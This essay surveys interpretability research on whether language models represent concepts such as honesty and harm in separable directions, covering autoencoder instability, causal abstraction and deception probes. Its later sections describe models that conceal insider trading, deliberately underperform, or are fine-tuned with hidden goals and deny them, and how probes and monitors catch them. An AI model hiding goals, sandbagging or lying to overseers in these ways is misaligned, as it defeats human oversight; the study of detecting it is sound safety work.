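Sometimes a single direction is not enough to represent a concept. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) defines a feature with several dimensions as reducible if a rotation and a shift can split its coordinates into two parts that are either statistically independent or form a mixture. The latitude and longitude of places, for example, might be independent. In a mixture, one part stays constant for some inputs while the other varies. Breeds of dog would be a mixture if each had its own direction and only one were active at a time. A feature that no rotation and shift can split in either way is irreducible.

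Suppose a model places the days of the week evenly around a circle, with day $k$ at

$$\Big(\cos\frac{2\pi k}{7},\ \sin\frac{2\pi k}{7}\Big).$$

Monday ($k=0$) is at $(1,0)$, Tuesday at about $(0.62,0.78)$ and Sunday at $(0.62,-0.78)$. If the first coordinate is 1, the day is Monday and the second coordinate is 0. If it is 0.62, the day is Tuesday or Sunday. The coordinates are therefore not independent. Rotating the circle doesn't make them independent, because a straight line crosses a circle at most twice, so one coordinate always leaves at most two possible values for the other. For the same reason, no line contains more than two of the seven days. Under a literal reading of the definition, even two days on a line would make the feature a mixture, but Engels and colleagues measure how close a feature comes to meeting each condition instead of requiring a yes or no.

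They looked for such features by grouping autoencoder directions that pointed in similar ways and examining what each group reconstructed. In GPT-2, a small model from 2019, they found circles for the days of the week, the months of the year and the years of the twentieth century. When they ranked 1,000 groups by irreducibility, the days came 9th, the months 28th and the years 15th.

They then tested whether models use the circles by asking 49 questions of the form "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 correctly and Llama 3 8B answered 29. GPT-2 also has the circle, but it answered only eight correctly, about as many as guessing would give. So a model can have an organised representation of a concept without using it for a task it seems suited to.

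In the two larger models, Engels and colleagues replaced one day's position on the circle with another's and set the rest of the activation to its average over all the questions. In the early layers, this changed the answer almost as effectively as replacing the whole activation. Moving the point to other places in Mistral's plane suggested that the model reads the day from the angle. These results are good evidence that the circle carries the information the model needs, but weaker evidence that one can change the day alone, because the experiment overwrote the rest of the activation.

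The best way to find the circle also depended on the layer. At Mistral's eighth layer, a probe trained on the weekday questions worked slightly better than one fitted in the plane found by the autoencoder, lowering the score of the original answer relative to the new one to −2.58, against −2.01. But at the sixth layer, the same trained probe had no useful effect (0.03), while the one from the autoencoder still worked (−2.32).

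Whether features count as separable depends on which changes of coordinates the definition allows. Suppose concepts A and B in the two-dimensional example vary independently, each by any amount between 0 and 1. The activations then fill a slanted parallelogram that no rotation can turn into an upright rectangle, so A and B together would be one irreducible feature by Engels and colleagues' definition. The rewriting rule used above, which is linear but not a rotation, separates them. No linear map can separate the weekday circle into independent features, because it would only turn the circle into an ellipse. If the definition also allows curved changes of coordinates, a single number, the angle, describes the whole circle.

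Engels and colleagues found few features of this kind that people could interpret, and they don't know whether few exist or their method misses most of them. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, add examples from Llama 3.1 8B, including ages, temperatures and colours. When they gradually moved activations from the typical position of "Wednesday" to that of "Thursday", the model's predictions changed smoothly.

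### Do larger autoencoders find the same features?

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) examined whether a large enough autoencoder finds the features that a network uses. They tested whether the features are complete and whether they can be divided further. They compared eight autoencoders trained on the same layer of GPT-2, with between 768 and 98,304 features each, and two trained on Google's Gemma 2 2B.

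Their first method, stitching, inserts a feature from a larger autoencoder into a smaller one. If the smaller one then reconstructs activations better, the new feature adds information it lacked. If reconstruction gets worse, the new feature duplicates information already there and should replace an old feature. In GPT-2, most of the features that improved reconstruction had a cosine similarity below 0.7 with every feature in the smaller autoencoder. Of the 1,536 features in the second smallest autoencoder, 657 had no close match in the smallest, including one that responded to the phrase "make sure".

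Other features in larger autoencoders each resembled several features in a smaller one, which suggested that they were combinations of those features. For example, a small autoencoder may use "blue" and "square" together, while a larger one can learn "blue square" as a single feature. The penalty on activity favours the single feature.

Leask and colleagues therefore trained another autoencoder on the 49,152 directions that one of their autoencoders had learned. It rebuilt each direction from about four of 2,304 more basic ones. The direction for Albert Einstein broke down into directions for science, famous people, Germany, words that start with a capital E and a few others. Given a set of these components, a language model picked the matching feature out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

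There is strong evidence that small autoencoders are incomplete, but weaker evidence that large ones find only compounds. The second autoencoder explained just 55% of the variance in the directions. And as Grindrod argued about meanings, rebuilding something from parts doesn't prove that it was made of them. GPT-2 may use "Einstein" as a unit even if its direction is close to those for Germany and science.

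A related problem is absorption. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, give the example of a feature for words starting with L. If the autoencoder also has a feature for "lion", that feature can also encode the first letter, and the general feature may then not activate on "lion". *A is for Absorption* (2024) measured this in Gemma 2 autoencoders by comparing their features with probes for the first letters of words. Absorption was more common in larger autoencoders and in those that used fewer features at a time. For L, two features predicted the first letter noticeably better than one, which suggests the autoencoder had split the concept. For N, one feature did about as well as two.

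A feature that seems to stand for honesty could have similar gaps. If an autoencoder had a separate feature for lies about product recalls, its general dishonesty feature might be inactive when the model lies about the heater, even though every example that activates it is a lie.

### Do two training runs find the same features?

An autoencoder starts from random weights, so a simple way to test whether its features are unique is to train it again from different ones. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) reported that its training runs were robust to a change of random seed, but it compared only two seeds. Paulo and Belrose trained two autoencoders with 32,768 features on the same layer of Pythia 160M, a small research model, using the same text in the same order. An algorithm then paired the features of one with those of the other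 to make the pairs as similar as possible. A pair counted as shared if matching by encoder vectors and matching by decoder vectors both produced it, with cosine similarities of at least 0.7.

By this standard, the two autoencoders shared only 42% of their features. Even after seven more runs, about 35% of an average autoencoder's features had no match in any of the other eight. Two autoencoders trained on Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 features each, shared about 30%. Many unmatched features were easy to interpret, such as one that responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. A feature can therefore have a clear meaning and still not be found in another run.

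Earlier studies had found that over 90% of GPT-2's features were shared. Paulo and Belrose attribute the difference partly to size and partly to design. Newer autoencoders often keep a fixed number of the most active features and set the rest to zero, instead of penalising activity. This design, called TopK, reconstructs activations better, but its features are less consistent between training runs.

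Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) report a higher rate in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 TopK autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features, and calculated how often each feature of one autoencoder reappeared in the others. The average was about 75%. This isn't directly comparable with Paulo and Belrose's 42%, because the model is different, the autoencoders are smaller and only the decoder vectors had to match. Individual features also varied widely, with about 52% reappearing in at least 95% of the other runs and about 10% in at most 5%.

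The unstable features mattered less. Gerasimov and colleagues compared removing stable features with removing four times as many unstable ones, because unstable features are active less often. Removing the stable ones did much more damage to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions. Unstable features also tended to respond to superficial things such as fragments of words. Automatically written descriptions mentioned a substring for 39% of unstable features and 11% of stable ones. If honesty had its own feature, it would probably be among the stable ones.

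More training reduced the instability, but about 8% of features were still unstable after ten billion tokens. The older design with a penalty reduced this to 0.3%, but its reconstructions explained about 83% of the variance in the activations, compared with 89% for TopK. So researchers can get more agreement by choosing a different method, but agreement between runs of one method doesn't show that it has found the units the network uses.

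According to Gerasimov and colleagues, Heap and colleagues showed in 2025 that autoencoders trained on networks with random weights can yield features with plausible automatic descriptions. An untrained network presumably has no concepts to find, so a convincing description is poor evidence for a feature. As a control, Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their procedure on a GPT-2 with random weights. Its features could also score well on automatic interpretation, but hardly any were stable. Stability therefore distinguishes a trained network from an untrained one, which interpretability scores may fail to do.

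The unstable features may differ because they describe the same thing in different ways. To test whether this could happen, Gerasimov and colleagues built artificial data from 100 known directions in 32 dimensions, with 20 of the directions in a single plane. Autoencoders recovered the other 80 almost perfectly in every run. The directions they learned for the plane varied from run to run, and each reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Bhalla and colleagues give a similar explanation for curves. An autoencoder can reconstruct a circle of weekdays with a few features that span its plane, or with many that each respond to a short stretch of the circle. Two autoencoders may divide the circle at different places and both reconstruct it well.

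### Causal abstraction and maps that are too flexible

Causal abstraction tests whether a network follows a particular algorithm, rather than listing the network's features. Suppose a network receives three digits and returns the last digit of their sum. We think it first computes $S$, the last digit of the sum of the first two digits, and then adds the third. We need a map that specifies which part of an activation stores $S$. We run the network on 1, 2, 3 and on 4, 5, 6, then copy the part that stores $S$, which is 9 in the second run, into the first run. If we are right about the algorithm, the first run should now compute $9+3=12$ and the network should answer 2. We repeat this with many pairs of inputs and count how often the prediction is correct.

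A common version of the method learns a rotation $R$ of the activations and transfers a fixed number of the rotated coordinates. As Lee and colleagues write it, the new activation is

$$h^*=R^{\top}\big[(I-\Pi)Rh_{\text{base}}+\Pi Rh_{\text{source}}\big],$$

where $\Pi$ keeps the chosen coordinates and sets the others to zero. This works only if $S$ is stored in a flat subspace. Since models seem to store some concepts on curves, it is tempting to allow maps that bend as well as rotate.

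However, a sufficiently flexible map makes the test worthless. Suppose the network has memorised the answers to all 1,000 combinations of digits, never adds anything, and assigns each combination a random activation. We can still define a map that labels the activation for each input $(a,b,c)$ as $(S,b,c)$. This loses no information, because $S$ and $b$ determine $a$. The label for 1, 2, 3 is $(3,2,3)$. Replacing its $S$ with 9 gives $(9,2,3)$, which is the label for the input 7, 2, 3. The network has memorised 2 as the answer to that input, which is also the answer the algorithm gives.

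The test would succeed for every pair of inputs, even though the map does all the addition and nothing in the network computes $S$. It would also succeed for the rival algorithm that adds the second and third digits first. Sutter and colleagues argued in 2025 that if the map can be any non-linear function, researchers can align almost any network with any algorithm, so a successful alignment reveals nothing about the network.

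Linear maps can also give misleading results. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* cites a finding by Kornblith and colleagues about comparing two networks on a limited set of inputs. If each layer has at least as many dimensions as there are inputs, and no input's activation vector is a linear combination of the others, then some linear map will match one network's activations to the other's exactly. For the same reason, a linear probe with 4,096 weights can usually fit any labels on 1,000 examples, even random ones.

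### Can several descriptions be correct?

Someone who believes in separable features can answer part of this well by pointing out that a quantity can be real even if it can be described in several coordinate systems. For example, whether today is twice as hot as yesterday depends on whether we use Celsius or Fahrenheit, but whether the temperature rose twice as much today as it did yesterday is the same on both scales. Similarly, two autoencoders that divide the circle of weekdays differently may still represent the same circle.

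Gerasimov and colleagues found some agreement of this kind in GPT-2, where the unstable features of one autoencoder spanned roughly the same subspace as those of another. But that subspace was large, with an effective size of 59 to 65% of the layer's dimensions, so this agreement does little to show where any particular concept is. They also acknowledge that their artificial example shows only how instability could arise, and that some of it may have other causes.

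The other answer is to restrict the maps. In the example with the digits, a map fitted to 900 of the inputs could not predict the labels of the other 100, because their activations are at random places. Testing on new inputs would reveal this failure. One can also run the same test on a network with random weights and discount whatever succeeds there too.

Any particular restriction is harder to justify. One advantage of a linear map is that the next layer could extract the same information in a single step. But that layer then applies a non-linear function to the result, and several layers together can respond to a curve. Allowing only linear maps might therefore miss some concepts the network uses, while allowing any map would find concepts the network doesn't use. The best restriction would presumably allow whatever the rest of the network can compute, but applying it would require already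 understanding the rest of the network.

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* considers a different objection, that developers have one particular network, and if two directions are orthogonal in it, this is a fact about that network even if they would not be orthogonal in an equivalent one. The paper agrees, but limits the fact to those weights and the procedure that produced them. A broader claim requires showing that the orthogonality recurs in other training runs. The narrower claim may be enough for an auditor who has to approve a single model.

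### A separate position or a retreat?

A defender of separable features could accept almost all of this. Few people who say that a model has an honesty feature mean that it has one at every layer, for every input and by every measure. If fixing the model, the layer, the inputs and the permitted maps always leaves one correct answer, and if some choices are better than others because they match what later layers use, then the third view is a more careful version of the first.

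This view becomes a separate position if it claims that several ways of dividing an activation into concepts would remain equally good even if we knew everything about how the network computes. The disagreements between autoencoders don't establish this, because they are evidence about a method with known faults, such as a tendency to combine features that the network may keep apart. The best case for the claim is the circle of weekdays, which can be divided into features in many ways. But the model's answers depend on the angle around the circle, so describing the circle by angle fits what the network does better than the alternatives.

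Only the version in which some choices are privileged predicts that methods differing in size, design and starting point will agree more as they improve, particularly on features that affect the model's behaviour. Gerasimov and colleagues' results give this prediction some support, since the features that mattered most in GPT-2 were also the ones that kept reappearing. Paulo and Belrose's results support it less, because agreement fell as the autoencoders grew. Neither experiment covered honesty or harm.

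Even the moderate version affects claims about honesty, because nobody can list all the situations in which a model might lie, whereas a researcher can specify Othello positions or questions about weekdays almost completely. A claim that honesty is separable on some set of examples therefore leaves open whether the same direction would be useful when the model lies in a situation outside that set.

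## Whether honesty and harm each have one internal representation

To pass the read-out test, a probe for honesty has to detect kinds of dishonesty that its training examples didn't include. Researchers have trained many such probes, but not all with the same labels, so a probe can learn to detect false sentences, sentences the model disbelieves, or attempts to mislead. The heater model's "no" is all three, but some other answers are only one or two of them.

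| Answer to the customer | Is it true? | Does the model believe it? | Is it meant to mislead? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "No recall", from a model that knows of one and is protecting sales | no | no | yes |
| "No recall", from a model that never learned of the recall | no | yes | no |
| "No recall", when there is none, from a model that wrongly thinks there is one and is protecting sales | yes | no | yes |
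| "It passed every safety test last year", which is true, to distract from the recall | yes | yes | yes |
| "No recall", as a salesman's line in a story the user asked for | no | no | no |

A probe trained only on honest answers and lies like the one in the top row could learn any of these distinctions or a mixture of them.

### Truth directions and negation

The early work studied true and false sentences. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark trained linear probes on short statements, such as which country a city is in, and found that activations separated the true ones from the false ones. Azaria and Mitchell trained classifiers on similar statements. Levinstein and Herrmann then showed that these classifiers misclassified negated versions of the statements they had learned from, as *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) recounts. A classifier with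 this fault might accept both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France".

Bürger and colleagues (2024) accounted for such failures with two directions instead of one. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026), which compares simple and complex probes for deception, calls them "truth" and "polarity". In a simplified version, the activation for a statement is

$$h=\tau\,g+\tau s\,q,$$

where $\tau$ is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, $s$ is 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one, and $g$ and $q$ are orthogonal. The product $\tau s$ is 1 whenever the statement would be true without its "not". So $g$ tracks whether the sentence is true, and $q$ tracks whether Paris and France belong together.

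Suppose $g$ has length 1 and $q$ has length 1.5. If the training set contains only affirmative statements, $s$ is always 1 and the natural probe is $g+q$. Its reading is $\tau(1+2.25s)$, which is 3.25 for a true affirmative statement and −3.25 for a false one, so it classifies all the training data correctly. But it misclassifies every negated statement, because the reading is −1.25 for a true one and 1.25 for a false one. A probe trained on both kinds of statement can recover $g$, which works for both.

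This favours the view that truth has a separable direction, since $g$ still works after a change that makes the first probe fail. Claims about separability also have to specify the inputs, because tests on affirmative statements alone would have given no reason to prefer $g$ to $g+q$. Neither result concerns honesty, because the model was processing sentences written by someone else.

### Probes for intent

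Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) tried to detect intent with a probe. According to Natarajan and colleagues, the model receives an instruction to pretend to be either an honest or a deceptive person, followed by a prewritten statement such as "The blue whale is the largest mammal on Earth". The probe learns to tell which instruction the model received. The statement is the same in both cases, so the probe can't succeed by detecting whether it is true. The probe also excludes the last five tokens, so it uses only activations from before the claim is clear.

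The probe had an AUC above 0.96 at detecting models that concealed insider trading or deliberately underperformed on tests. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen dishonest answer scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one, so 0.5 is chance and a lower value means the probe tends to rank them backwards. This suggested a general deception direction, since lying about whales has little in common with concealing insider trading. But the probe also flagged some completely honest answers, and later tests found that such probes often flag fiction.

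Natarajan and colleagues applied the method to Google's Gemma 2 9B and tested it on ten collections of honest and deceptive answers. With the original instructions, the average AUC was 0.69. They then wrote instructions for 16 kinds of deception, including evasion, bluffing, forgery and white lies, and trained a probe for each. They also tried many other wordings of the basic honest-deceptive contrast. The best single probe, chosen on separate examples, reached 0.72, while picking the best of the 16 for each collection gave 0.80. When they varied the instructions, the layer, the topic of the facts and the tokens the probe read, the instructions explained 71% of the variation in performance and the topic explained 2.5%.

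They conclude that deception comes in several forms and that researchers shouldn't expect a universal detector. The gap between 0.72 and 0.80 overstates the evidence for this, because the best of 16 probes will look good partly by luck when it is chosen on the test data. Luck doesn't explain the whole gap, though. When they chose a probe on half of a collection, it also came first on the other half 45% of the time, compared with about 6% by chance. But when they generated new examples of each kind of deception, the matching probe was among the best three in only 8 of 16 cases. The probes for evasion, exaggeration, false alarms, forgery, tricks and white lies also gave such similar scores that they were close to interchangeable, so the 16 named kinds of deception don't each have their own internal signal.

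When a separate linear probe was trained on each of the ten collections, nine of the probes had an AUC of at least 0.993. Linear probes could therefore detect the different kinds of deception separately, but the researchers didn't find one probe that could detect them all. This counts against a single deception direction, at least one that this method could find. It doesn't favour holism, since a network with several separable features for different kinds of deception would produce the same result.

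### Deceiving or obeying?

The original probe did worst on questions from the MASK benchmark where the model knew the facts. Its AUC was 0.37, so it usually gave the truthful answers higher deception scores than the lies. In one example, the model plays a Boeing spokesperson told to protect the company's reputation. An airline executive asks whether Boeing knew about software problems before two fatal crashes, and the probe flags the truthful answer as deceptive. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the probe may score truthful answers as deceptive when the role calls for a lie.

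A simpler explanation is that the probe detects disobedience. Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested this with questions such as "What is 7+6?" and an instruction to answer in square brackets. The model's prepared answer was either "(13)", which is correct but breaks the instruction, or "[11]", which is wrong but follows it. In Llama 3.3 70B, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probe had an AUC of 0.17 for telling correct answers from wrong ones, where 0.5 is chance. All the other earlier probes they tested scored 0.39 or lower, except one whose scores tended to be reversed on other tests. The probe with the largest training set, about 130,000 responses, scored 0.03, so a large training set doesn't help if honesty and obedience go together throughout it.

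They also had three models play 15 characters whose beliefs conflict with the facts, such as a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a loyal Party member from *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. They counted an answer as a lie if it contradicted what the model consistently says as an ordinary assistant. When the true answers came from the ordinary assistant and the false ones from the characters, most probes had AUCs between 0.86 and 0.94. But a probe could separate these answers by detecting the instruction to play a character. When both the true and false answers came after that instruction, the AUC of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probe fell from 0.86 to 0.44. The AUC of another probe, which reads the activations as the model answers "Did you lie?", fell from 0.90 to 0.33.

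Two other studies separate deception from the circumstances that usually accompany it. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) finds that one deception probe responds to deceptive instructions whether or not the model goes on to deceive, so it can't distinguish successful deception from failed deception. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) compares the directions for instructed and unprompted lies. The two became more alike after the researchers removed the direction that distinguished the two settings, so part of the original difference came from the prompts rather than the kind of deception.

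Von Klinski and colleagues then trained a linear probe meant to avoid these shortcuts. They used simple facts about cities, Spanish words and chemical symbols, in affirmative and negated form. They added yes-or-no questions with an instruction to always give the wrong answer, so that a correct answer disobeyed the instruction and was also less likely for the model to write. The new probe scored 0.98 on the characters in Llama, whichever instruction preceded the true answers, and at least 0.90 in the two other models.

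The best evidence for a separable representation is that, in each model, one direction learned from elementary facts also worked for astrologers, wizards and phlogiston chemists, none of whom appeared in its training data. Its perfect scores on the bracket test are less impressive, since the training data were designed to remove that shortcut. But this direction tracks agreement with the ordinary assistant's beliefs, not an intention to mislead, so it should flag the salesman's line in the story but not the true statement about last year's safety tests. Von Klinski and colleagues also expect there to be shortcuts nobody has tested for. In one of the models, the "Did you lie?" probe scored almost perfectly on all their tests for known shortcuts but only 0.17 on the characters.

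### Does finding many directions mean many representations?

One can count the directions that reveal deception instead of sorting it into kinds. In *Caught in the Act* (2025), Boxo and colleagues had six models from the Qwen family and its relatives argue for right or wrong answers to exam questions. They trained a linear classifier to recognise the deceptive arguments, removed its direction from every activation, and trained another classifier on what was left. Repeating this shows how many directions can be removed before classifiers can no longer detect deception. They found many, which suggests that deception is spread widely through the activations.

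However, this procedure can find several directions for a concept that has only one. In the earlier example in two dimensions, concept A lay along $a=(1,0)$, concept B lay along $b=(0.6,0.8)$, and the probe $p$ read A perfectly. Suppose each concept is either present (one unit) or absent, and all four combinations are equally common. Ablating $p$ leaves only the part of the activation that lies along $b$, and its size is

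$$0.6\times(\text{units of A})+(\text{units of B}).$$

This comes to 0 if both are absent, 0.6 for A alone, 1 for B alone and 1.6 for both. A second classifier that reports A whenever the value is above 0.5 will be right in three of the four cases. The network stored A only once, but the second classifier appears to have found another direction for it because the first classifier removed the wrong one. In a space with thousands of dimensions and many overlapping concepts, this could happen repeatedly. A long list of directions could therefore come from one representation or many, so the result doesn't favour any of the three views.

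### A larger collection of falsehoods

Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, in *Telling FIBS*, try to get a general detector by using far more varied examples and more flexible probes. They avoid the word "deception" because it usually implies intent. Their target is a knowing falsehood, which a transcript contains if the model's last answer asserts at least one statement $s$ that the model $M$ believes to be false in that context $C$:

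$$\mathrm{Bel}_M(\neg s\mid C).$$

The statement may happen to be true, as in the third row of the table of answers. A misleading truth doesn't count.

They accept any of the three substitutes for belief mentioned earlier as evidence of what a model believes. They call a falsehood contextual if the transcript itself shows that the answer contradicts the evidence, as when a model reads a recall notice and then denies the recall. They call it introspective if identifying it requires knowing something about the particular model. Contextual falsehoods are much easier to collect, because the same label applies to any competent model, and the probes were trained mainly on these.

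Their collection contains 163,016 transcripts in 28 families. About three quarters come from existing datasets to which Hollinsworth and colleagues added a question such as "Did you answer accurately?". The first answer and the reply to this question can each be honest or dishonest. The honest reply is "No" after a lie and "Yes" after an honest answer, so a probe can't succeed by detecting either word alone. Another 18% contain lies that models generated themselves in games, under instructions or pressure, or after a long conversation in which the assistant behaved disreputably. The researchers balanced honest and dishonest examples and kept any one family from dominating. They estimate that 0.74% of the labels are wrong.

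They compared four designs. The simplest trains a linear probe at each of several layers and averages the results. The second does the same with small neural networks. Both read a single token, while the other two combine information from many tokens and layers. The most flexible, the axial probe, is itself a small transformer, the type of network most language models use.

The probes kept improving as training data increased, up to the full set of about 153,000 transcripts. The flexibility of the probe design mattered less. In most of the larger models, the AUCs of the four designs were within 0.05 of one another, but in Kimi K3, a large open model, the two designs that combine tokens scored 0.98, compared with 0.89 for the linear probe. The agents in these comparisons were secretly pursuing a second task, and the best probes caught their actions more often than monitors that read only text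 did.

### The same denial from two models

One test compared two copies of Qwen3.6 27B that researchers had fine-tuned to pursue hidden goals, such as fabricating citations in answers about AI safety, and to deny this when asked. Both models denied having a certain goal, but only one had it and was lying. With the models' reasoning removed, the transcripts had the same structure, and nothing in them showed which denial was false. The axial probe distinguished the lies from the honest denials with an AUC of 0.995. At a threshold set beforehand, it flagged 94% of the lies and 3% of the honest denials.

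The two models have different weights, so their activations might differ for reasons unrelated to lying. Another test rules this out by comparing each model's denial of its own goal with its denials of goals it didn't have. The AUC was between 0.90 and 0.997 for five of the eight models, 0.81 and 0.83 for two more, and 0.63 for a model trained to deliberately do badly at mathematics. The questions in this test name different goals, so the wording differs. Differences between models could explain the first result and differences in wording the second, but that would take two separate coincidences.

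In both tests, the lies concern a goal on which the model received special training and the honest denials don't, so the probe might be reacting to the familiar subject. But Hollinsworth and colleagues trained the probe on other kinds of falsehood, so it had no obvious opportunity to learn that special training is a sign of lying. The results are therefore good evidence that falsehoods about the contents of a transcript and falsehoods about the model itself have something in common that a probe can detect.

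A probe may not have been necessary to read the honesty signal. The researchers also asked each model "Did you respond truthfully?" and compared the probabilities it gave to a reply admitting that it had lied and a reply denying it. This comparison had a median AUC of 0.913 across the eight models, while the axial probe had a median of 0.908. The model's disposition to admit the lie was usually too weak to show in its answer, but it was typically as informative as the model's internal activations. The separable view could explain this if the honesty signal produces the disposition, and the behavioural view could explain it if the probe reads the many influences that make an admission more likely.

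The probe's AUC on the model trained to fail at mathematics rose from 0.63 to 0.93 when Hollinsworth and colleagues included an example of the hidden behaviour in the conversation. They argue that without the example the model may not have believed that it had the goal, in which case its denial was sincere and the probe was right. A separate method for interpreting activations supported this. But if a low AUC can be evidence that the model lacked the belief, the AUC alone can't show whether the probe works. Testing the probe also requires independent evidence of what the model believed.

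Hollinsworth and colleagues trained one of the eight models to steer business customers towards a fictional company that rents out computing power and to deny doing so, but to behave normally with customers on the free plan. When asked about the goal, the model gave both kinds of customer the same denial, but the probe flagged 94% of the denials to business customers and only 2% of those to free customers. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the character the model adopts for free customers may "believe" it has no such goal. On that interpretation, the same weights produce lies to one customer and sincere answers to another. Von Klinski and colleagues would judge both denials by what the model says as an ordinary assistant. Whether there is one honesty representation therefore depends partly on whose beliefs count, as the third view implies.

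### What a successful detector leaves open

A good detector of knowing falsehoods is not necessarily evidence that a network has one representation of honesty. Lies about products, programming errors and hidden goals might each produce their own signal, with nothing in common. A flexible probe could learn to respond to any of these signals and so pass the read-out test on all three kinds of lie.

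A linear probe can respond to all three signals even if they have no direction in common. If the signals lie along orthogonal directions $u_1$, $u_2$ and $u_3$, a probe along $u_1+u_2+u_3$ responds to each of them. To rule this out, researchers could train a separate probe on each kind of lie and test it on the others. If there is a common direction, each probe should transfer. The probe that von Klinski and colleagues trained on elementary facts is better evidence of a common direction than the axial probe, because it was unlikely to learn separate cues for different characters from such narrow training data.

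Hollinsworth and colleagues' results don't establish how often the flexible probes combined cues. On politically sensitive questions that models made in China often answer falsely, all four designs had AUCs of at least 0.98 in every model except the smallest, so the simple probes were enough there. But the designs that combine tokens did better in a test where a hint could lead the model to change its answer to an exam question.

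Follow-up questions also complicate matters, because a probe that reads the activations while the model processes "Did you respond truthfully?" may find a state that the question produced. A person who has misled someone without thinking about it can recognise the lie when asked, even if they didn't think "I am lying" at the time. Similarly, a model might compare its answer with the facts only when prompted to. Before the prompt, its activations would contain the information needed for that comparison but no single state of dishonesty.

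The test with hints also defines belief by behaviour. Hollinsworth and colleagues asked each model an exam question ten times without pressure and kept the question only if the answer was always the same. They treated that answer as the model's belief, and a different answer after the hint as a knowing falsehood. To detect whether an answer matched the model's belief, the probe therefore had to predict from activations in one conversation how the model would have answered in another.

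The probe's success shows that the difference has an internal basis, which the probe can detect during a single answer. It can't show that this basis is a belief rather than just a set of causes that make the model answer as it does, because the labels didn't distinguish the two. People can accept the whole result whether they think beliefs are dispositions or separate internal states, though in the second case they need another reason to think that the unpressured answer reveals a belief.

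### Harmfulness and refusal

"Harmful" is ambiguous too, since it can describe a request, the answer to it, or the subject of a text. A news report about a poisoning, for example, is about harm but needn't cause any. Developers also train models to refuse harmful requests, so a probe that appears to detect harm may instead be detecting that the model is about to refuse.

Zhao and colleagues reported in 2025 that language models encode harmfulness and refusal separately. Testing this claim requires harmful requests that the model answers and harmless ones that it refuses. For example, a model may comply with a dangerous request disguised as fiction, or refuse a harmless question about how to "kill" a computer process. If a probe trained on other examples flags the disguised request but not the computer question, it is tracking harmfulness rather than refusal. Models can also do something other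 than refuse or comply when a request is harmful. Hollinsworth and colleagues cite work by Panfilov and colleagues on models that lie in response to unsafe questions.

If the separation holds up, it supports the view that harmfulness has its own feature, rather than being only an aspect of how the model responds. When a model represents a request as harmful in the same way whether it refuses or complies, its immediate behaviour doesn't reveal that representation. But the representation might cover only what developers trained the model to refuse, not every kind of harm.

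People disagree about what counts as hate speech, which is a kind of harm. Ponde, Agarwal and Banerjee (2026), in *Are You Thinking What I'm Thinking?*, compared activations for 100 hateful and 100 other tweets about the 2020 US presidential election. They divided the average distance between sentences of different classes by the average distance between sentences of the same class. In GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI, the ratio was 1.41 when the classes were computer science and Shakespeare, but only 1.01 when they were hateful and other tweets. BERT, an older model, gave similar results.

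They conclude that the distinction largely disappears inside the models. But distances add up differences in every dimension, so they can hide a difference that a probe would find. Suppose the activations of each class scatter by one unit in each of 2,880 independent dimensions, and the class averages are four units apart along one direction. The ratio of typical distances would be about 1.001, but a probe along that direction would classify about 98% of examples correctly. The result shows that hatefulness is not the main difference between tweets in these models, but it doesn't show whether hatefulness has a direction.

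### Are there several moral concepts or one?

Psychologists also disagree about whether harm is one moral concern among several or the basis of them all. In Moral Foundations Theory, care (the concern about harm) is separate from fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity and, in some versions, liberty. According to a rival theory, people judge an action wrong to the extent that they see it as harming someone.

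Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, looked for five moral foundations in 14 models. For each foundation, they averaged a model's activations over about 200 short scenarios and subtracted the average for a contrasting set. They then tested whether the resulting direction separated Reddit posts that people had labelled with that foundation from a baseline of ordinary social norms. All five directions did so in all seven models that had been trained only to predict text. Yu and colleagues see this as support for several foundations over a single dimension of harm.

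The evidence for this is weaker than it seems. The directions carried over from invented scenarios to real posts, which is a fair test, but Yu and colleagues counted any AUC above 0.55 as success, and that is close to guessing. Some of the directions also compare one foundation with the others. That subtraction cancels what the foundations share, so it would hide any shared component for harm.

Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, compared each foundation with neutral sentences instead, which preserves what the foundations share. He trained probes for six foundations on the fully open OLMo models. In the smallest model, the six directions had an average cosine of 0.26 with one another, compared with 0.013 for six nonmoral concepts such as tense and number. So the foundations' directions are distinct but share a component. That component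 might be moral, but it might also reflect emotion, since sentences about cruelty or betrayal are more emotional than neutral ones. Reblitz-Richardson didn't test this second explanation.

With labelled examples, the probes separated each foundation from neutral text almost perfectly. But when Reblitz-Richardson grouped the moral sentences by the similarity of their activations, without using labels, the groups barely matched the foundations (0.03 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match). This fits the view that a concept may be readable to someone who knows what comparison to make, even if the network doesn't sort its inputs by that concept.

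Harm seems to divide further. In a version of Llama 3.1 8B, Yu and colleagues found separate groups of autoencoder features for physical suffering and emotional distress. This is only weak evidence that the model represents the two separately, because autoencoders readily split one concept into several features.

### What is left over in a moral dilemma

A nurse gives a dying patient an unapproved painkiller because following the rules would mean hours more agony. If care and authority are separable features, one might expect the model to represent this dilemma by combining them. Reblitz-Richardson generated 20 dilemmas for each of the 15 pairs of foundations, trained a probe to tell each kind of dilemma from neutral text, and measured how much of the probe's direction the two foundations accounted for:

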